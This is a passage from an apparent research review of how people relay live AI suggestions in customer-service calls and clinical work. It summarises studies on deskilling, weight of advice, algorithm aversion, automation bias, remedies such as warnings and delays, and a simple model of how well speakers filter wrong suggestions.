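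A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

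| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (AI still in use on other days) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. They appear to have kept about half of the gain afterwards, but the three doctors with the lowest detection rates before AI did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the final phase, which raised the group's overall rate. In a model that allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the final phase were 1.03 times those before AI, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34, which is consistent with a fair amount of learning or deskilling. This estimate does not adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the final phase, and the doctors had had well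 over a year of extra practice by then, so either change could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had changed how they paid attention but had not forgotten how to find a growth. It is also possible that AI did not cause the Polish decline.

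The other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Scientific American cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, a concern that is much better established in medicine than actual skill loss.

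We should be careful about applying the colonoscopy studies to conversation. During a colonoscopy, the doctor searches a moving picture, and the software highlights something already on the screen. The nearest equivalent in a human relay is an alert, such as the warning to emergency dispatchers of a possible cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who gets used to the alert might listen less closely for the signs. The studies are less informative about whether a support agent will forget the refund rules, because that depends more on memory than on attention.

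### AI feedback between calls

AI can also coach speakers between conversations. The speaker then works without live suggestions, so any improvement is an improvement in unaided work.

*How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of about 150 call-centre agents at a European financial company. Each agent met one-to-one with a trainer about every two weeks. Trainers had previously picked three calls to discuss, and both trainers and agents complained that these were unrepresentative. In 2023, trainers for two of the five teams began receiving an AI analysis of every call, including its topics, hold time and communication style. The agents had no direct access to the analysis.

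Calls became about a minute, or 9% to 10%, shorter. They shortened by 17% for newer agents and 7% for longer-serving ones. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, though the evidence for that is weak. Newer agents spent less time with customers on hold while they looked for answers, which suggests they had learned things they previously had to look up. Longer-serving agents used fewer filler words and hedges, which may not always be an improvement, because some answers need a hedge to be accurate. Some agents may also have hurried because they knew their trainer could now see data on every call.

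Fouarge and colleagues argue that this kind of coaching avoids two risks of direct AI help: that workers follow instructions blindly, or that they get more information than they can handle. For the risk of overload, they cite a 2021 study by Luo and colleagues, an early test of AI coaching for sales agents. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment from the same period, found that AI feedback could raise employees' productivity, but that telling employees the feedback came from AI could lower their productivity.

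Results were weaker when agents had to seek out the feedback themselves. In September 2026, the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* published an experiment by Abdulhalim, Kim, Ofek and colleagues with support staff at a US software company. According to Nordqvist's *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (2026), the researchers built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction from a call. Some agents could check their predicted scores daily on a dashboard, which for some also showed how they compared with their team. Offering the dashboard had little effect overall. Agents who chose to look at it improved, but less if it included the team comparison.

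The agents who looked may have been the ones most determined to improve. Success was also measured by the model's own prediction, so agents could have learned to raise that prediction without making customers any happier. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company. In a randomised trial of tutoring by Kim, Kim and colleagues, AI diagnoses of pupils' learning needs improved their academic results. Some tutors may not have used the diagnoses, which could have limited the benefit there too.

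### Why catching errors takes skill

In the refund call, the agent has some chance of catching the wrong card because he vaguely remembers an email. A colleague who joined last month, after the email went out, would have learned the refund window from the suggestions and could already have told dozens of customers that they have 45 days. The card would match everything she knows about the refund window, so she would have no reason to question it, and having her relay the suggestion would offer almost no protection against this error.

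Learning from suggestions can make wrong suggestions more harmful, because people can learn wrong rules as easily as right ones. If the system crashed, a worker who had learned the wrong answer "45 days" from it would give that answer to the next customer from memory, without hesitating. Because the chat would be short, an analysis based on chat length would count it as a sign of learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI could impede learning by promoting outdated practices from its training data, and note that the company they studied had a fairly stable product and set of questions.

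Some things are therefore safer to learn from a tool than others. The best support agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, and a beginner who picks up this habit from a tool can use it for years. Policies change, so agents who are supposed to check the tool need to learn them from another source. At the financial company, new agents took a four-week course before they handled calls. An employer might cut such a course once live suggestions let beginners work at full speed, but those beginners would then know only what they had learned from the tool.

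None of these studies measured whether speakers who knew more stopped more wrong suggestions, so this argument is mostly based on logic. Knowledge may also not be enough, because the agent who remembers the email could still read out the card. But people probably can't reliably spot a wrong policy without knowing the right one or having time to look it up. An employer could check what its agents know by asking them policy questions during a planned outage.

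### Who becomes an expert, and who gets paid

The software company's tool learned from its best agents, so future versions will need new experts to learn from. The evidence on beginners is mildly encouraging. They seem to have learned something, and the tool cut the quit rate among agents with less than six months in the job by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. This estimate is less reliable than the main results. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. If it hired fewer beginners as a result, it would have fewer experts later.

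Existing experts may also contribute fewer new solutions. Agents with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for agents with less than three months, but the gap closed within five months. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If the best agents mostly send the model's replies, the next model will have less to learn from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this decline, since agents who got a later version of the tool gained as much in their first month as those who got an earlier one. The study probably ended too soon to detect it.

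Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed in their 2023 draft that top workers generally are not paid for the training data they provide. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. These bonuses depended on targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. An expert who spends an extra 20 minutes working out a new fix may miss her speed target, and she earns nothing when the tool later suggests that fix to thousands of colleagues.

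The experts who supplied the tool's examples could even lose money. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them. The tool helps weaker agents most and experts gained little from it, so higher targets would hurt the experts. This is speculative, because the researchers had no data on individual pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to reward people for helping to train the AI. One manager told them that some contact centres already have highly skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This seems more practical than tracing each suggestion back to the agent whose chats it came from, and it gives experts a reason to keep working out answers of their own.

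## Why people accept or reject advice while they are talking

In the refund call, the agent half remembers an email that contradicts the card on his screen. Which one he trusts depends on how much weight he gives to advice. Psychologists have measured this for decades, but mostly in people working alone, with nobody waiting for an answer.

### How researchers measure the influence of advice

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees some advice and answers again. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice:

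weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a support agent guesses that a refund takes 10 days to reach a customer's bank account. An AI tells her 20 days, and she changes her answer to 13. Her weight of advice is (13 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.3. It would be 0 if she had stuck to 10 days and 1 if she had switched to 20. It can also be negative. If she had lowered her answer to 8 days, perhaps because she thinks the AI always exaggerates, it would be −0.2.

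*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in earlier experiments moved, on average, only about 30% of the way towards advice. They should generally move about halfway if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own answer. Advice from software seems to get more weight. In one study, family doctors who estimated cancer risk with AI help moved an average of 54% of the way towards the AI's advice.

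If the agent's first guess had also been 20 days, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers have to drop cases in which the advice matched the person's first guess. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. But this version ignores direction. An agent who hears "20 days" and goes from 10 down to 7 would score 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.19, as if she had moved towards the advice.

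Neither version can be calculated for most live conversations, because nobody records a first answer. If the agent in the refund call says "45 days", the record shows that his words matched the card, but not whether, without the card, he would have said 30 days, said 45 anyway or put the customer on hold. Many answers are also not numbers, and a choice between granting and refusing a refund has no midpoint. An employer could make agents type a first answer before each suggestion appeared, but that would interrupt the call and might make them think harder than they usually do.

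*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random. In 51 of those 140, the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 29 times (57%). In the 120 consultations where the suggestions were hidden, the leading diagnosis was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of those cases (40%).

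Most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have happened without the advice, because a misleading case can fool the doctor and the software in the same way. After adjustment, visible advice raised agreement with wrong diagnoses by 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the true effect could be large or zero. An employer could use the same method in a call centre to estimate the average influence of suggestions, but could not use it to show what influenced an agent on a particular call.

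### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other on whether people trust software. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In its first study, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business-school students had done. Some first saw the results of 15 predictions by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own predictions, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on the next ten students, at a dollar for each close prediction.

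In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen a model's results were less likely to choose it, even if it had done better than they did. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may forgive their own bad shortcut but stop trusting a satnav that picks the same route.

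*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their tasks included estimating something in a picture and predicting how popular a song would be. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result, so ignoring a tool isn't necessarily the careful choice.

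The two findings are compatible, because people can start out trusting software and lose that trust when they see it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with a tool that generates diagrams in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

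Those bids were only 6 cents lower for the less reliable tool, though it was worth 20 cents less. At that reward, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. People therefore underbid far more for the reliable tool. Participants had to write their own instructions, so some may have doubted themselves more than the software.

In three later studies, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they have some control over its answers, even if they can only modify them slightly. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another possible explanation: people may feel differently about algorithms when deciding for someone else than when deciding for themselves. This may be relevant to support agents, who decide for someone else, but it needs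 a direct test.

A good tool can also make people careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. If the same is true of live suggestions, a better tool could leave speakers less prepared for its remaining errors.

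Speakers work under most of the conditions that encourage trust in advice and few of those that encourage aversion to it. They can change any suggestion before passing it on, and they often don't learn that one was wrong, because the complaint may reach a different agent. The errors agents do notice are garbled names, irrelevant cards and late suggestions. An agent could therefore come to distrust a tool for obvious, mostly harmless mistakes but still believe a tidy card that gives the wrong refund window. This is an inference from the experiments, since none followed speakers over months of calls.

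### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest recent experiment, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

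Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. They were also 18.3 percentage points less likely to name the right diagnosis as their first choice. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

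The averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed recommendations did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of useful help, and the trial cannot separate the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that could separate them. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below what participants achieved without AI.

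Rosbach and colleagues measured how often advice overturned a correct judgement. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the professionals estimated the same images again with an AI's predictions on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because a common genetic test requires that share of tumour cells.

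In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In another 29, the AI's advice led a participant from a wrong answer to a right one. Estimates still got closer to the truth on average, but most of the improvements did not cross the 25% line, so they did not turn a wrong answer into a right one.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
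|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

People relied on the AI more with the countdown. They did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they made larger mistakes when they did. With only 19 cases in each column, the comparison could easily miss a moderate change in frequency. Some of the 38 reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same number. The experiment had no group that did the second round without help.

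The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. The risk for someone who is right and then sees wrong advice must be higher. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted wrong AI advice to their detriment in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those assessments, so the rate when it was wrong was 10%. Most of the difference between 0.2% and 7% could come from how often each AI was wrong, rather than from how readily people followed it.

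People can do much worse than this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Like the Pakistani trial, this experiment compares bad advice with good advice, so the difference overstates the harm relative to having no AI. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

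### Which pressures of live talk have been tested

In all of these experiments except the Spanish one, participants studied an image or a written case with nobody waiting for them to speak. Live conversation adds time pressure, divided attention, targets for short calls and ready-made wording to read aloud. The evidence on these four factors is very uneven.

Of the factors that affect whether people accept advice, time pressure has been tested most directly, in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found people rely on automation more when they are rushed, while others found they rely on it less. The experiment also allowed ten seconds with a silent image, whereas the agent in the refund call has only about three seconds.

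Studies describe divided attention well but have seldom measured the errors that occur. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 researchers conducted simulated video interviews while an AI suggested follow-up questions. Several described a split in attention, and one compared it to "having a conversation with two people". They could dismiss bad suggestions at once, but had to compare good ones with the question they already had in mind. Some kept wondering about a rejected suggestion after the conversation had moved on. A better tool may therefore demand more attention from a conscientious speaker, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters were less attentive when they had a better tool. Both could be true, because the interviewers were trying out a new tool and felt personally responsible for their questions.

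The interviewers' ratings of their own mental workload did not differ significantly with and without AI. They asked about nine or ten follow-up questions per interview with AI, compared with six without it, but the interviews with AI also lasted around three minutes longer. Everyone did the interview without AI first, so practice may account for some of the change. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when a suggestion is wrong.

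Two other studies suggest that people under strain copy more. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) found that people used more AI-written content when the AI's responses coincided with higher mental load. This is only a correlation. A long, detailed answer could be both harder to read and more useful to copy. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), volunteers practised emotional support in simulated chats with AI-suggested replies. One copied suggestions directly when unsure what to say, while others trimmed them or combined several. Suggestions can also add to the strain. In *Understood* (2025), a test of live conversation prompts for adults with ADHD, one user said that unrelated suggestions "left me confused and overwhelmed".

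The effect of handling-time targets on how carefully agents check suggestions is still an assumption. A countdown on one image is a poor test of it, because an agent with a target can choose where to save time over a whole shift. She might check a suggestion about a large refund carefully and rush through ten delivery questions, or she might stop checking altogether. An experiment would need to change the target itself and count the agents' wrong answers.

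Fluent wording may also make people more likely to accept advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that confident, well-written text could make automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving the same wrong fact to two groups of speakers, to one as a finished sentence and to the other as a rough note, and counting how often each group repeated it.

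Doctors in the Spanish study faced several of these pressures together, since they had to talk, listen and read at once. Their final three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% of those without. The suggestions appeared to help most with hard cases and to reduce accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the easiest quarter. But Cusacovich and colleagues classed cases as easy if doctors without AI had done well on them, which makes the unaided group look better in those cases. The estimate of the overall benefit may also be too high for normal practice, because the doctors could not look anything up and one of the three authors is affiliated with the tool's vendor.

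### Suggestions that change the speaker's mind

A suggestion can influence what speakers believe as well as what they say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

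This matters for a human relay because speakers may repeat the same kind of suggestion many times a day. An agent whose tool keeps describing customers' complaints as misunderstandings might start to see them that way. She would then have less reason to question the next suggestion, and she could keep the same attitude in conversations without AI. Nobody has shown this effect in a workplace, and participants in the writing experiment used the assistant only briefly.

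Later work suggests that the influence varies and may fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study with 200 participants, conversations with a language model temporarily shifted people's values towards personal concerns. Participants also wrote their own advice, and the researchers checked whether each person's advice was more similar to the messages that person had received than to messages another participant had received about the same dilemma. This comparison is useful because people discussing the same problem will share some vocabulary anyway.

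Other decisions seem harder to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. A speaker's praise for a tool is therefore weak evidence that it changes what the speaker does, and indifference may be equally weak evidence that it has no effect.

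Suggestions that serve a sales target can mislead customers even when they are accurate. Suppose the customer with the headphones is within the refund window after all, and the agent's card reads "Offer store credit with a 10% bonus." The shop does offer this, so an agent who checks the card will find no error. But the customer asked about a refund, and she may not realise that she can still get her money back. The agent may not notice that the suggestion favours the shop, especially if his own bonus depends on sales.

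The usual argument for giving weight to advice depends on the adviser meaning well towards the person who has to decide. Here the employer chooses the advice, the speaker delivers it, and the listener is harmed if it is bad for her. Tools already give this kind of help, for example in conversations with customers who wanted to cancel a subscription in Zhang and Narayandas's trial. The customers' better mood does not show whether they chose well. None of the experiments on wrong advice tested suggestions that were accurate but favoured the seller.

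### Remedies and their cost in a live call

A common proposal is to have people answer before they see the advice. *AI Consilium (2026)*, a study of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Physicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. This is not evidence that answering first protects people from wrong advice.

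In a chat, an agent could draft a reply before seeing the tool's suggestion, but this would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. On the phone, the customer usually hears the agent's first answer. A tool that waits for the agent to speak before checking his answer preserves his independent judgement, but if he gets the refund window wrong, he has to correct himself in front of the customer. Answering before seeing the advice therefore suits slow channels and serious decisions better than routine calls.

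Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably prevent people from accepting wrong ones. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment saw explanations on the screen, including marks on the cells the AI had detected, but still abandoned correct answers.

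A link to a source might work better than an explanation, because it lets the speaker check the claim instead of reading more of the AI's reasoning. These experiments did not test that. How hard the claim is to check seems to matter, since the same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. In the refund call, a card showing the relevant sentence and the article's date would take the agent a second or two to read, while opening the whole article could mean putting the customer on hold. Interviewers in Liu and colleagues' study liked to see where a suggestion came from, but had little attention to spare for reading about it during the conversation.

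A deliberate delay could give speakers time to think for themselves, but its benefit in live conversation is unmeasured, and even unintended delays cause problems. Liu and colleagues' tool took 1.9 or 3.3 seconds on average, depending on the version. Interviewers complained of awkward silences, and some suggestions arrived after the topic had changed. The volunteers in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* also found that slow suggestions became less useful and sometimes broke the flow of the chat. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats two seconds as a practical minimum for current models, and any deliberate delay would add to that. Delaying every suggestion looks like a bad idea for phone calls. A delay only before an irreversible action, such as issuing a refund, would affect fewer moments and is more promising.

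Warnings have the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three other language models. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

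This is a worthwhile gain, though it is unclear from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced it. A colour is quicker to read than a written explanation, so it suits a live call better. But three extra models have to rate each suggestion before it appears, which adds cost and possibly delay. Their ratings also depend on having the right information. Language models' training covers a lot of medicine, but it gives them no independent information about one shop's refund window. If all three relied on the same outdated article, the light next to "45 days" would probably be green, and the agent would have even more reason to trust that answer.

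Training does not lengthen a call, but it is uncertain how much it helps people reject wrong advice. The physicians in Pakistan were still influenced by flawed recommendations after their 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and it may have helped somewhat. The evidence for experience is clearer. In Rosbach and colleagues' model, each step up a four-level scale of experience reduced reliance on the AI by 0.06. Someone with more than 15 years in the field would therefore rely on it 0.18 less than someone with under five, on a scale where the average was about 0.5. Reliance also fell slightly when people had been confident in their unaided answer.

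A general course on AI errors might make agents more suspicious of every suggestion, including the many that are right. Teaching them a specific policy change would avoid this and take a few minutes before a shift. Employers could compare the two kinds of training by showing agents a mix of right and wrong suggestions in practice calls.

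## How well the human filters wrong suggestions and uses right ones

A speaker can prevent errors by rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions, but can also cause errors by ignoring right ones. Whether the speaker and the AI together do better than either alone depends on how often each happens. Few studies have measured this, and nearly all are from medicine. In the studies that allow a comparison, people were at best slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad.

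### A simple model of the relay

Suppose customers ask a shop's agents 1,000 questions, and a tool suggests an answer to each. One suggestion in ten is wrong, like the 45-day refund card. The agents pass on 20 of the 100 wrong suggestions. They reject the other 80 and answer those questions themselves, but get 30% of them wrong, adding 24 errors. They use 720 of the 900 right suggestions. They answer the remaining 180 questions themselves and get 15% wrong, adding 27 errors. In total, customers hear 71 wrong answers, an error rate of 7.1%.

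The same calculation works with other numbers. It needs five quantities:

- a, the chance that a suggestion is wrong (10% here)
- w, the pass-through rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that the speaker passes on (20%)
- r, the correct-use rate, which is the share of right suggestions that the speaker uses (80%)
- h1, the chance that the speaker's own answer would be wrong when the suggestion is wrong (30%)
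- h0, the chance that the speaker's own answer would be wrong when the suggestion is right (15%)

The share of listeners who hear a wrong answer is then:

a × (w + (1 − w) × h1) + (1 − a) × (1 − r) × h0

In the example, h1 is higher than h0 because people often make mistakes on the same questions as software, as in the Spanish consultations. The table shows what happens as the pass-through rate rises while the other numbers stay the same.

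| Who answers | Customers who hear a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Agents without the tool | 16.5% |
| The tool without agents | 10.0% |
| Agents who pass on 20% of wrong suggestions | 7.1% |
| Agents who pass on 60% of wrong suggestions | 9.9% |
| Agents who pass on 80% of wrong suggestions | 11.3% |

In the last row, the agents follow wrong suggestions as often as right ones, so they aren't filtering at all. Their error rate is an average of the tool's and their own, weighted by how often they follow the tool: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 16.5% = 11.3%. Whenever w equals r, the relay can't beat both the human alone and the AI alone, whatever the values of a, h1 and h0. To beat both, the human has to tell wrong suggestions from right ones. General suspicion doesn't help, because if these agents followed only half of all suggestions, right or wrong, their error rate would rise to about 13%.

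Agents who can partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones may still not outperform the tool. To do so, they must correct more wrong suggestions than they replace right ones with wrong answers. In this example, that requires them to pass along fewer than about 61% of the wrong suggestions.

It gets harder for the human to help as the tool improves. Suppose only 2% of the suggestions are wrong, and the agents still ignore a fifth of the right ones. Even if they caught every wrong suggestion, they would correct about 14 errors per 1,000 questions and add about 29 of their own. Customers would hear a wrong answer 3.5% of the time, compared with 2% from the tool alone. But the formula counts a wrong delivery date and a wrong drug dose as equal, so this result alone doesn't justify removing the agents. An agent who adds many small errors could still be worth having if she stops the rare disastrous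 one.

The model also assumes that speakers who reject a suggestion answer about as well as they usually would. An agent who rejects the 45-day card probably remembers the new rule, so he should be wrong less than 30% of the time. An agent who rejects a correct card may believe an old rule, in which case she should be wrong more than 15% of the time. The model therefore probably overestimates errors in the first case and may underestimate them in the second, and we don't know by how much.

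### Wrong drafts that doctors did not correct

The most direct estimate of how often people let AI errors through comes from written messages. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Each flawed draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

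With only four flawed drafts, the average depends heavily on how hard those particular errors were to notice. Doctors might also take more care with a real patient. But the doctors could reread each draft without anyone waiting for a reply, so a speaker in a live conversation would probably find it harder to catch similar errors.

Clinicians ignore most drafts in real use, which limits the harm from bad ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one live pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later phase that included nurses. If doctors used a fifth of drafts regardless of quality and missed two-thirds of the errors in them, about 13% of flawed drafts would reach patients. But they would also discard four-fifths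 of the good drafts, so the tool could do little to reduce their own errors. This estimate is very rough because it combines different groups of doctors.

Clinicians also edit most of the drafts they use. In the third pilot, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit. But editing a draft doesn't necessarily correct it. A doctor can shorten a reply and make it friendlier without noticing that it leaves out an urgent warning. In a simulation from Hu and colleagues' review, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

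### Choosing which advice to follow

To tell whether people filter advice, researchers need to know how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) measured both at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. They then read a language model's feedback and could revise the plan. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, so the feedback never affected anyone's care.

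The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each change would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would, 35% would take it further away, and the rest would do neither. Health workers followed 34% of all recommendations. The percentages below are calculated from the study's averages per patient.

| Kind of recommendation | Followed if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it took the plan further away |
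|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including changes to the patient's recorded history and examination | 37% | 34% |

If we treat the physician's plan as correct, the correct-use rate was 37% and the pass-through rate was 34%, so the health workers barely filtered the suggestions. They were clearly better at judging prescriptions and advice than tests. The overall figures understate this skill because the health workers followed only about a quarter of the recommendations about history and examination, most of which were helpful.

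The health workers' choices of tests show weak filtering. After the feedback, they added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one (3.7%) was positive, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested patients much more broadly. The feedback did lead them to remove 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but they also removed one that would have been positive. The model's feedback in that case was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The formula does not account for errors like this, in which a speaker turns a right suggestion into a wrong action.

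Health workers were much more positive about the feedback than these results justify. They said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in only 0.5%, though reporting one meant extra paperwork. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed. The physicians, who compared the plans without knowing which came after the feedback, found an error in 64% of the original plans. That share was 0.9 percentage points lower after the feedback, which is indistinguishable from no change.

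The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard, because physicians make mistakes and two good doctors can treat the same patient differently. These flaws in the standard would make the health workers look worse at filtering than they were. Some of the bad recommendations came from poor information. When the researchers replaced the health workers' notes on symptoms with the physicians' notes, the recommendations about tests improved. But the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

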